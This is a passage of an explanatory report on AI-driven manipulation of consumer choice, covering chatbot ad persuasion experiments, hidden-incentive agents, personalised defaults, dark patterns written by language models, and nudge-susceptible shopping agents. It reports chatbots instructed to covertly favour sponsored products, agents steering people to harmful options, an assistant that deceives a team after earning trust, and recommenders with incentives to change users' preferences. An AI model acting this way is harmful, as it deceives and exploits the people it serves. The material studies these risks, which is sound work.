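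In the search model from the first section, suppose half of the thirty policies are relevant to the traveller and examining each one takes effort equivalent to 0.05 of value. The best policy is then worth about 0.94 on average, and a chatbot that can compare all thirty could recommend it. But the traveller will accept anything worth at least 0.55, so the operator can recommend whichever policy above that level pays the highest commission without the traveller going back to the list. This assumes the traveller can tell what the policy is worth, even though the chatbot wrote the description.

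### Choosing an e-book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can steer a shopper's choice. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked, but because of a logistical problem the researchers later paid them its price instead. In every group, a random fifth of the books on display were sponsored, and only one group knew this.

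The first group used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books moved to the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, three American (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back the five books that best matched its query, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row that participants could swipe through.

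In one version, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions. In the second, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The third added a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the last, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
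|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The detection score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed no bias score zero.

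Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and people using the search page did not pick one clearly more often than that. People using a chat that listed sponsored books first did, but not significantly more often than those using the search page. The rate rose by a large amount only when the researchers told the models to persuade, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

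### Little effect from position, a large one from wording

Position, the part of this experiment that most resembles a default, had little effect. Even the first book in the row was not strictly a default, because shoppers still had to choose it. The gap of 34 percentage points between listing sponsored books first and promoting them came from what the chatbot wrote. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about persuasion, but it provides little evidence on whether shoppers would be as likely to keep a product the chatbot had already selected as employees are to keep a pension default. Rank may still matter in ordinary searches, because people choosing a book to keep may read further down a page than people who want a quick answer.

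To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues analysed the descriptions in about 1,200 conversations. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, and used 67 more words on average to describe them. Outright false claims were rare. The models gave the other books caveats and warnings 55 points more often, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often.

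Caveats about the other books most strongly predicted that someone would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of the others and then links to the reader's tastes. Lavish praise did not predict this choice, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained it. These are correlations, since the models picked their techniques to suit each conversation, and some readers may have prompted both more caveats and more persuasion.

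Still, the results suggest how a chatbot can shrink a shopper's consideration set without removing anything from the screen. The four unsponsored books were always visible, but a reader who sees one glowing paragraph and four lukewarm sentences may seriously consider only one book. The chatbots could not replace good books with worse ones, because the system fixed the share of sponsored books and drew them at random from close matches. A company that also controlled which five books appeared would have more power than the experiment measured.

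### Labels and concealment

Labels and a warning reduced the share of participants choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants.

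Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't use it to reassess the chatbot's advice. Only one of the five books was labeled, so readers couldn't tell from the label that the caveats about the other four also served to promote the sponsored one. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Most people did not notice the persuasion. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named really were sponsored. The detection score for the labelled version is harder to interpret because participants who saw the label may not have thought of an openly promoted book as "bias".

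Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Models told to hide it wrote more evenly about the different books, and the share of people choosing a sponsored one fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. The gain over random choice and the detection score both fell by about half. A company that expects customers to leave if they notice the persuasion might well accept this trade-off.

If manipulation is hidden influence, the two unlabelled persuasive chatbots manipulated people, and the labelled one did so to a much lesser degree. All three manipulated people on the trickery account, because the sponsored books were chosen at random, yet the chatbots presented them as especially suited to the reader and gave warnings about the other books that they would not have given had those books been sponsored.

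### How much did participants lose?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had really convinced participants, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money.

Indifference may explain why the steering worked. The sponsored books were picked at random from close matches, so they were probably as suitable on average as the rest. Most participants also preferred $1 to a book that cost about $7, so many of them can't have cared much which one they got. Like the Google users who switched to Bing for a dollar, people who are nearly indifferent are easy to sway and lose little by it, though the publishers of the other books would lose a great deal.

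The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept it, so this is equivalent to about one in seven of them changing their minds. People who had seen the labels all along reacted just as strongly, which suggests that they had not learned what they wanted to know from the labels. But the debriefing also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have put some people off a book they would otherwise have enjoyed.

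Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched. But they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

The participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Both conditions probably made them easier to steer. But a real advertiser could promote each book to the readers most likely to want it. One of the researchers had an eBay research grant, but it did not fund this study.

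### Steering people towards harmful options

A seller has most to gain from steering shoppers when its product is worse than the alternatives. The e-book experiment did not test that case, but Sabour, Liu and colleagues did in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), though only with imaginary decisions. They gave 233 people three situations each, either financial or emotional, with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a product that didn't exist or one that encouraged dependence, and responding to an emotional problem by withdrawing or blaming oneself.

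Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first tried to help them. The second had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same incentive plus a set of established psychological tactics.

With the second agent, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of the financial cases, compared with 28.3% with the helpful agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a smaller gap.) In the emotional cases, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The hidden incentive also kept people from finding the best option. In the financial cases, 5.3% switched to it, compared with 31.7% with the helpful agent.

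The psychological tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches. Salvi and colleagues likewise got their largest effect from a plain instruction to persuade, so a company would need no special expertise to build such a chatbot.

Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to the manipulative agents found them helpful, depending on the agent and the type of decision, compared with 87% and 98% for the helpful agent. In the financial cases, 13% of those with the second agent and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

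These switches measure harm better than the e-book choices do, but they are a worse measure of what people would do with their own money, because someone about to pay for a product might discover that it doesn't exist.

### What users notice

People seem to dislike this kind of steering when they recognise it. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 chatbot users in their late teens and twenties and showed them pairs of replies in which one reply contained a dark pattern. In one pair, a user had asked what colour of light helps people fall asleep, and one reply added a list of lamps with prices. Thirty-one participants found this manipulative, and only one of them preferred it to the neutral reply. Fewer participants noticed subtler patterns, with 17 noticing excessive flattery and 19 noticing padding that prolonged the conversation, partly because participants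 thought both were normal for a chatbot.

Shi and colleagues' high detection rate for product promotion is compatible with the low rates in the e-book experiment because their participants could compare the promotion with a neutral reply, and interviewers asked them directly whether anything felt manipulative. The user in their example also hadn't asked for products. Someone who asks a chatbot what to buy expects recommendations, so a biased one doesn't stand out.

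Some participants planned to defend themselves by telling the chatbot they did not want to buy anything. Others thought there was little they could do, since users can't guard against something they don't notice.

### A watchdog for conversations

A second program could alert users when a chatbot tries to manipulate them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate AI model reads every reply, and the dog barks when the model detects one of five dark patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The researchers tested the tool on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies.

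Without help, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that came with a dark pattern. This fell to 53.7% when the dog barked and showed a short prompt that they could dismiss. The rate was 63.0% when they had to write an answer to the prompt before continuing and about 60% when they had only read about dark patterns beforehand, but neither differed significantly from the rate without help. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the dismissible warning is better than the other two approaches.

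One of the scripted replies compared two real hotels in Paris and warmly recommended the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the participants without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the warning they could dismiss.

The warning did not make people measurably better at recognising manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who got the warning reported no greater awareness of dark patterns afterwards. They may have become more reluctant to follow the chatbot in general. Nearly a third of the barks came in response to replies the researchers had scripted as neutral. The researchers counted only the steered recommendations, so a general reluctance would have looked like success even if it also led people to reject good advice.

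Favouring a brand was the least effective of the five dark patterns. Across all the groups, participants chose the favoured option 29% of the time, compared with 77% for suggestions that came with flattery. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think that two named alternatives may be easier to scrutinise. Participants could also check the hotels' ratings through links to Google, whereas those in the e-book experiment had to rely on the chatbot. Checking other sources therefore seems to be a good defence, but shoppers then have to do some of the searching that the chatbot was supposed to save them.

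### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a last resort. By the end of August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In October, it had more than 100,000 advertisers and its ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

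Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a specially built language model uses several turns of the chat to work out what the user wants, runs an auction among advertisers and places the sponsored content.

OpenAI's stated rule is to label ads clearly, keep them separate and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company also checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads, to help keep them away from people in emotionally vulnerable situations.

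Google sells advertising in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October 2026 it extended this advertising to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promised clear labels to distinguish advertisements from ordinary recommendations. Some advertisements appear inside the answer as a row of products that users can swipe through, closely resembling the display in the e-book experiment. *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* (Schwartz, 2026) shows examples. In November, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described a single answer with four sponsored placements.

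Google also seems to have tested a display that mixed sponsored products with unpaid ones, under the headings "Sponsored" and "All products". Even Barry Schwartz, who has covered search engines for many years, could not tell from the screenshots whether the products under "All products" were advertisements (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, 2026), so the labels were not clear enough.

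Google may soon bring advertising to its Gemini chatbot as well. On 5 December, Dosi (2026) reported in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that a job listing at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, revealed plans for advertisements based on users' conversations.

None of this is evidence that either company instructs its models to favour advertisers in their answers. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) describes an analysis in which advertisers were rarely among the sources AI Mode used. This is consistent with Google keeping ads separate from answers, although a list of sources doesn't show how favourably an answer describes each product.

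The e-book experiment suggests that keeping a chatbot's answers independent of advertising matters more than labelling the ads. Putting sponsored books first changed few people's choices as long as the chatbot described every book neutrally, but labels did little to protect people once it argued for the sponsored books.

The independence of a chatbot's recommendations is much harder for users to check than the label on an advertisement, because a user who gets one answer can't know how it would have read without the advertiser's money. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from their commercial interests, and having independent auditors inspect the instructions companies give their models. Auditors would also have to look for products missing from the answers, because a chatbot that never mentions a rival product leaves no biased description to find.

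## Defaults and menus fitted to each person by AI

In the e-book experiment, the chatbots linked sponsored books to each reader's stated tastes. A company can also fit the default or the list of options to the person. The train company ticks the same £6 policy for every buyer, but if it knew which buyers usually untick boxes and which never look at them, it could tick a different policy for each group. This is personalised presentation, in which a system uses data about each person to set that person's choice architecture.

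A single default can already be very effective, as the pension plans showed. Fitting it to each person can benefit users further if different options suit different people. It can also benefit the company further if some users will put up with more than others.

### Yeung's hypernudge and Sunstein's personalised defaults

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every driver, even an ambulance driver. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position and the latest traffic. Yeung calls this kind of guidance a hypernudge. The software keeps rearranging a person's options in response to that person's behaviour and to trends among all its users, and it sends the data to the company for other uses.

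Yeung finds hypernudges more troubling than ordinary nudges because one company can apply them to millions of people at once, using algorithms that outsiders can't inspect. She infers their power from how they work and does not measure it. Her example, route guidance, is also one that most drivers welcome, since they want the fastest route too. The same data and much the same software could be used to send hungry drivers past a restaurant that had paid for the detour.

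Users' acceptance of the terms of service may not justify these practices. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. Companies also collect data for uses they have not thought of yet, so they can't describe those uses when they ask for consent. And she argues that people have a separate right not to be deceived, which they don't give up by agreeing to data processing. Personalization also makes disclosure harder. A cafeteria could explain on one sign why the fruit is at the front, but it would need a different sign for each customer if the layout changed for each one.

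Sunstein has proposed using personalisation for the opposite purpose. A single default suits some people badly, and requiring everyone to choose takes up their time. A default based on a person's earlier choices, or on what similar people chose, might avoid both problems. In the American pension plan with a default of 3% of pay, for example, an employer who could predict which new staff would have saved more without the default could set a higher rate for them.

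### A firm with two kinds of user

The search model from the first section shows when a firm's targeting would hurt its users. Suppose every alternative is relevant (q = 1). Some users have a search cost of 0.02 and keep any default worth 0.80 or more, while others have a cost of 0.10 and keep any worth 0.55 or more. The firm earns 1 − d from each user who keeps a default worth d and nothing from those who leave, so it wants to offer the worst default that people will accept.

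If 40% of users have the high cost, a single default of 0.80 keeps everyone and earns 0.20 per user. A single default of 0.55 earns 0.45 from each high-cost user but loses all the others, so it earns only 0.18 per user overall. The firm therefore offers 0.80. High-cost users get a good default only because the firm doesn't want to lose the low-cost ones. Once it can tell the two groups apart, it can offer 0.55 to the high-cost users alone.

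If half of users have the high search cost, the firm already prefers a single default worth 0.55. The low-cost users leave to search and average 0.80 after subtracting their search cost. Targeting lets the firm keep them by offering them a default worth 0.80, and nobody is worse off.

| High-cost users | Default | Firm earns per user | Low-cost users get | High-cost users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
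| 40% | 0.80 for everyone | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% | Separate | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.55 for everyone | 0.22 | 0.80, by searching | 0.55 |
| 50% | Separate | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

When fewer than about 45% of users have the high cost, sharing a default with people who would leave protects the high-cost users, and targeting removes that protection. Above that share, they have no such protection even without targeting. The two targeted offers are the same in both cases, so to tell whether they had harmed anyone, an inspector would also need to know what the firm would otherwise have offered to everyone.

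The firm also has to guess each user's type. If 40% of users are high-cost and the firm guesses right 70% of the time for both types, it earns about 0.23 per user. With the same mix of users but accuracy below about 55%, it earns more by giving everyone the same default.

Personalising for the user's benefit would reverse the result. If the firm gave each user the option that suited them best, users who find it hardest to switch would gain the most, because they settle for the worst options when left alone. But the firm would have to know what each user values. Exploiting users only requires knowing who won't switch, which the firm can learn fairly easily by watching who unticks boxes.

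### Tests of fitted settings and menus

Most of the experiments described below tested personalised messages, or rewards in simple games. Much less of the evidence concerns defaults or menus fitted to individuals.

The closest test of Sunstein's idea is *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014), which compared two versions of a program that recommended privacy settings. One, called MyPrivacy, fitted its recommendations to each user. The other had an identical interface but always recommended the settings that most people had chosen in a survey. Users preferred the fitted recommendations. The comparison was demanding because a sensible designer would otherwise use the most popular setting as the default. But users were judging recommendations, so the result does not show how many of them would have kept the fitted settings as defaults.

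*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports a study in which 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. For some players, an AI system narrowed the possible actions to a smaller menu and let the player pick one. These players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI system alone. In the search model's terms, the system raised q by removing poor options. But it fitted the menu to the fire, not to the player's tastes or weaknesses.

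Both systems were designed to help their users. Neither study tested whether a company could profit by giving worse defaults to people who rarely change them.

### Training a system to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to exploitation by training a system to steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network to predict choices, using records of 484 people playing a simple game. The steering system then practised on this network, because it needed far more practice than human players could provide. Finally, they tested it on 157 new people.

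In the game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the system decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. Even so, 70% of players' choices went to the square the system was promoting. The system placed rewards on that square when a player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them.

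The system adapted to each player's choices. But Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with an even split, not with a fixed reward schedule for all players. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from adapting to individuals.

Their second experiment suggests that a system can steer people somewhat without adapting to them. Players had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one. The system chose when the rare signals would appear but had no information about the player. Players still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Like an ordinary default, this schedule exploited a weakness that many people share.

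In a third game, players invested money with the system over ten rounds. The researchers tripled each investment, and the system decided how much to give back. When they trained it to earn as much as possible, it was generous at first, then gave back less, and returned nothing in the last round. When they used the same method to train it to equalise earnings, it narrowed the gap between itself and the players.

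*Learning to Lie* (2025) applied a similar approach to groups. In 25 human teams, an AI assistant behaved honestly for ten rounds and then spent fifteen rounds trying to lower the team's score. Scores fell below the level projected from the first ten rounds. The assistant lowered scores more when it used a model learned from data than when it used a psychological model of how people come to trust advice. Because the comparison is with a projection, tiredness or boredom in the later rounds could explain part of the fall.

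These results show that a system can find weaknesses in human choice without being told about them. They are less informative about shopping, because the players had only cents at stake and could not go elsewhere.

### When people differ enough for targeting to pay

*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) shows that personalisation helps a company only if the best design differs from person to person. People can respond differently to its designs even when the same design is best for everyone.

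In a hypothetical example, a company chooses between two text messages, A and B. Its customers vary in income, measured on a scale where the average is 5. Spending rises with income after message A and falls with income after message B. In one version of the example, average spending is 24.5 after A and 26.5 after B, but A works better for customers whose income is above 6. Sending each customer the better message raises the average to 26.9. In the other version, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Customers differ just as much, but A works better only for incomes above 11, which practically nobody has, so personalisation adds nothing to sending B to everyone.

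According to Shchetkina and Berman, the gain from personalization is larger when people respond very differently to the same design. It is smaller when one design is far better than the rest on average, or when the same people respond well to every design. If the people who act on one reminder would act on any reminder, knowing who they are doesn't help in choosing which one to send.

One study evaluated choosing a message for each person, using data from two large field experiments that had tested messages encouraging flu vaccination, one with 22 messages and the other with 19. Personalisation improved on the best single message by 4% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Much of the difference arose because the second experiment had more relevant information about each person. The study also found that adding more messages can reduce the gain from personalisation.

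Earlier results reviewed in the same paper vary even more. In some settings, targeting more than doubled the outcome. But in a study of free trials, giving everyone the shortest trial worked better than using machine learning to pick a length for each customer. In another study, targeting methods performed between 31% worse and 15% better than the best single policy, depending on the data available.

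The same reasoning applies to defaults. At the American company in Madrian and Shea's study, automatic enrolment raised participation in every pay band, so an employer who wanted more people in the retirement plan would gain little by limiting automatic enrolment to some employees. Tailoring the default contribution rate would make more sense, because employees differed in the rate they would have chosen.

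Targeting pays in the two-type example because the default of 0.80 earns the firm more from users with low search costs, while the default of 0.55 earns it more from those with high search costs. If the two search costs were 0.02 and 0.03 instead of 0.02 and 0.10, perfect targeting would raise earnings only from 0.20 to about 0.22. Imperfect guesses or customers' anger at discovering the practice could easily wipe out that gain.

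### Messages that a language model writes for one person

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of picking one from a list. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 233 students in Beijing dormitories. For five weeks, every student got a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. One group got it as text and another as an image. The third got the image plus suggestions that a language model wrote from the student's profile, recent consumption and earlier replies.

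The third group used 32.4% less electricity than before the experiment, compared with 16.0% for the image alone and 14.1% for the text. Hot water savings were 14.1% with the personalised suggestions, 11.5% with the image and 4.3% with the text, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The electricity result is impressive because it measures consumption rather than intentions. But the study had no group in which every student received the same practical advice, so the benefit may have come from getting advice at all rather than from personalisation. Only the personalised messages contained much about planning or particular appliances. Their advantage also stopped growing after the second week, even though the model kept learning about each student. Students reported their own meter readings, and only 169 provided enough usable electricity data. The messages cost about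 $8 per student and saved about $2 in utility bills.

Changes in intention may not last. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which conversations with a chatbot made parents more willing to have their children vaccinated against HPV. The increase had disappeared 45 days later, and reported vaccination did not rise.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of personalisation. In the study, 240 Americans with investing experience ranked three real but anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with a chatbot, and then ranked them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's views.

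For half of the participants, the chatbot adapted its style to their personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. Independently of this, for half of them it adapted the context, tying its arguments to facts such as their job, age, income and values. The evidence about the stocks and the order of the arguments stayed the same. The table compares participants with and without each kind of personalisation:

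| Outcome | Without context | With context | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Movement towards the chatbot's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Shift in investment ratings towards the chatbot's view | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| Increase in confidence | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 |

Swapping two neighbouring stocks counts as 2 in the second row, so personalised context produced the equivalent of one extra swap for every four people. Style had no clear effect on any outcome. Its effect on whether people changed their ranking was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

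Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each stock. After the conversation, these ratings moved towards the chatbot's view by about the same amount with and without personalised context. The ratings were noisy, so the true difference could be up to about 10 points in either direction. Still, personalisation may have done little more than change the order of stocks that participants already found about equally attractive.

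People who got personalised context noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or more correct. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore miss the chatbot's effect on decisions. The trickery account still applies even though the tailoring was not hidden, because the chatbot presented an assigned ranking as its own judgement and used facts about people's lives to make the ranking seem suited to them.

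Other research on persuasion gives reasons for caution. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages written from a reader's profile were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In large studies of AI conversations, how developers had trained and instructed the model affected persuasion more than personalisation did. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the effect of personalisation may depend on the subject, since a person's income and age bear directly on how they should invest.

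### Manipulation that nobody designed

A company can also end up with friction and bad defaults that nobody planned. Suppose an online shop uses software to test versions of its subscription page and keep whichever earns the most. A typical customer has a search cost of 0.02, so they stay only if the subscription is worth at least 0.80 to them. It is worth 0.60, so they leave. One version of the page loads slowly and asks for an extra confirmation, which raises the search cost to 0.10 and lowers the threshold to 0.55. The customer now stays, and the software keeps the slow page. The shop's staff may know only that this version earned more. If the software can also choose a version for each customer, it will learn to show the slow page to those who stay because of it, but not to those it drives away.

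Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. They give the example of a recommender that promotes long video series because people keep watching to avoid wasting the time they have already spent. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since a system may have too little data or training to discover it. Systems can also learn to manipulate by imitating human writing that contains manipulation.

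A system might even gain by changing what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him one. But the first one also turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. It breaks even after two recommendations and comes out ahead after three or more. A system that maximises total engagement will therefore convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

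Optimizing the system only for the next click removes this incentive, but the paper shows that a short horizon can create others. It also compares eight possible goals for systems that can change people's preferences. Each either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. This is a mathematical argument about what such goals reward, and it does not show that any existing recommender has changed its users' preferences.

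Whether a slow page that nobody planned counts as manipulation depends on how much intention the definition requires. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so a page that software found by trial and error might not count. Carroll and colleagues discuss a broader view, on which manipulators need only intend to reach a goal and be reckless about how they reach it. A shop that tells software to maximise revenue and never checks what the software does would qualify. If staff read complaints about the page and kept it anyway, the effect would be hard to call unintended on either view.

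### Dark patterns in interfaces written by AI

Language models can produce dark patterns even when nobody asks for them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models from around early 2025 to write 1,080 parts of online shops, such as search panels, shopping carts and cancellation pages. Four interaction designers then checked each one. They found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the parts and two or more in 30.6%. Deal banners, membership sign-ups and membership cancellations had the most problems, while search panels and order tracking had very few.

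Some instructions gave the models business goals, such as raising sales and reducing abandoned shopping carts. These goals did not include deception, but they raised the share of designs with a dark pattern by 15.8 percentage points. Instructions to serve the user, by making functions visible and tasks efficient, lowered it by only 5.8 points. These differences and the overall rate imply that about 52% of designs had a dark pattern when the instructions favoured neither side.

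The most common problems were using colour to draw people towards one option and leaving out essential information. The models also produced more than 30 designs that gave users no way back, including a shopping cart without a button for removing items.

Some of these designs might not mislead customers. The designers counted a product rating shown without the number of reviews, and a button may be missing only because the model left the page unfinished. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask human designers to do the same tasks, so we can't tell from the study whether the models were worse than people. Real shops use many dark patterns, so the models may largely have copied what they learned from existing pages.

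Chen and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Krauß and colleagues, in which 20 people used ChatGPT to make pages for an online shop and asked it to increase purchases or newsletter sign-ups. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT did not warn anyone about them. Someone who makes a shop this way may not know that the page is deceptive, especially if they have no training in design.

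In a second study with 216 designs, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing the instructions. Asking the models to respect human values worked better than asking for usability or explicitly telling them to avoid deceptive designs. Repairing existing pages may be harder. In another experiment they cite, GPT-4o was asked to make parts of websites less manipulative. It removed the code behind possible dark patterns in only 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

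## AI agents that choose on a person's behalf

Language models can write dark patterns, but they can also deal with them for a customer. An AI agent carries out a task, such as a purchase, on a person's behalf. It may read web pages and click buttons as a person would, or negotiate with a seller's software. Because it doesn't get tired or bored, an agent could read all thirty policies on the train company's list, or work through the four steps needed to refuse insurance.

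In the search model from the first section, using an agent lowers the search cost c. If c falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 and every alternative is relevant, the worst default worth keeping rises from 0.68 to 0.97, so the company would have to offer nearly the best policy to keep the customer. But this assumes that the agent keeps searching for as long as it is worthwhile and judges the options by what its user wants. In experiments, agents have often failed to do one or the other.

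### Groceries already selected

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery shop to buy food for a meal with friends. Each agent chose between two products in six categories, such as milk and pasta, which gave 21,600 choices. A third of the agents saw a neutral page, a third found one product in each category already selected, and the rest saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers promoted each product to half of the agents in each group, so the promoted products would get 50% of the choices if the promotion had no effect.

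The agents ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Half of them answered directly, and the other half first reasoned at length, step by step. The table shows how often they chose the promoted product:

| Page | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product marked for customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

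On average, more reasoning made agents less likely to keep the default but slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction mark. Models differed widely, however. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default only 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer influenced its choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept almost every default.

The shop was a copy of one that Ingendahl and colleagues used in a 2021 experiment with people. Both designs also influenced the human shoppers, but Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly. How much people enjoyed hard thinking made only a small and inconsistent difference.

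These choices may not have harmed anyone. The user had expressed no preference between two similar cartons of milk, and high customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to pick one. The experiment shows that a shop can largely decide what an agent buys when the user states no preference, but not that the agent would accept a bad product.

### A game in which the default can be wrong

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses a game with better and worse answers, in which players choose between baskets of prizes. Players know how many points each kind of prize is worth, but must give up 2 points to uncover how many prizes of one kind a basket contains.

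Suppose prize A is worth 20 points and prize B 10. The first basket contains 3 of A and 8 of B, worth 140 points in total. The second contains 6 of A and 4 of B, worth 160. Uncovering all four numbers deducts 8 points, so a player who uncovers them and picks the second basket ends up with 152. The default is the basket with the most prizes, which in this round is the first, so a player who accepts it without looking gets 140.

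People picked the basket with the most prizes in 51% of rounds when the game offered no default, and in 88% when that basket was the default. When it was the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini picked it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked it about as often as people did.

Accepting every default was a good strategy, because the default was the basket with the most prizes, which is usually worth the most. GPT-4o mini earned about 143 points a round without a default and 180 with one, compared with 175 for people. But the agents accepted the default just as often when it was not the best basket.

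Another version of the game recommended a basket at random and uncovered its largest number for free. People took the recommended basket 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. People earned about the same with a recommendation (172 points) as without one (171). GPT-4o had matched them without a recommendation, but no model earned more than 159 points with one. Agents that follow recommendations this often do well only if the person designing the choice wants them to.

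All eight models in the game are now old, but the grocery experiment used much newer ones and still found a strong default effect.

### Ratings, sales talk and stated preferences

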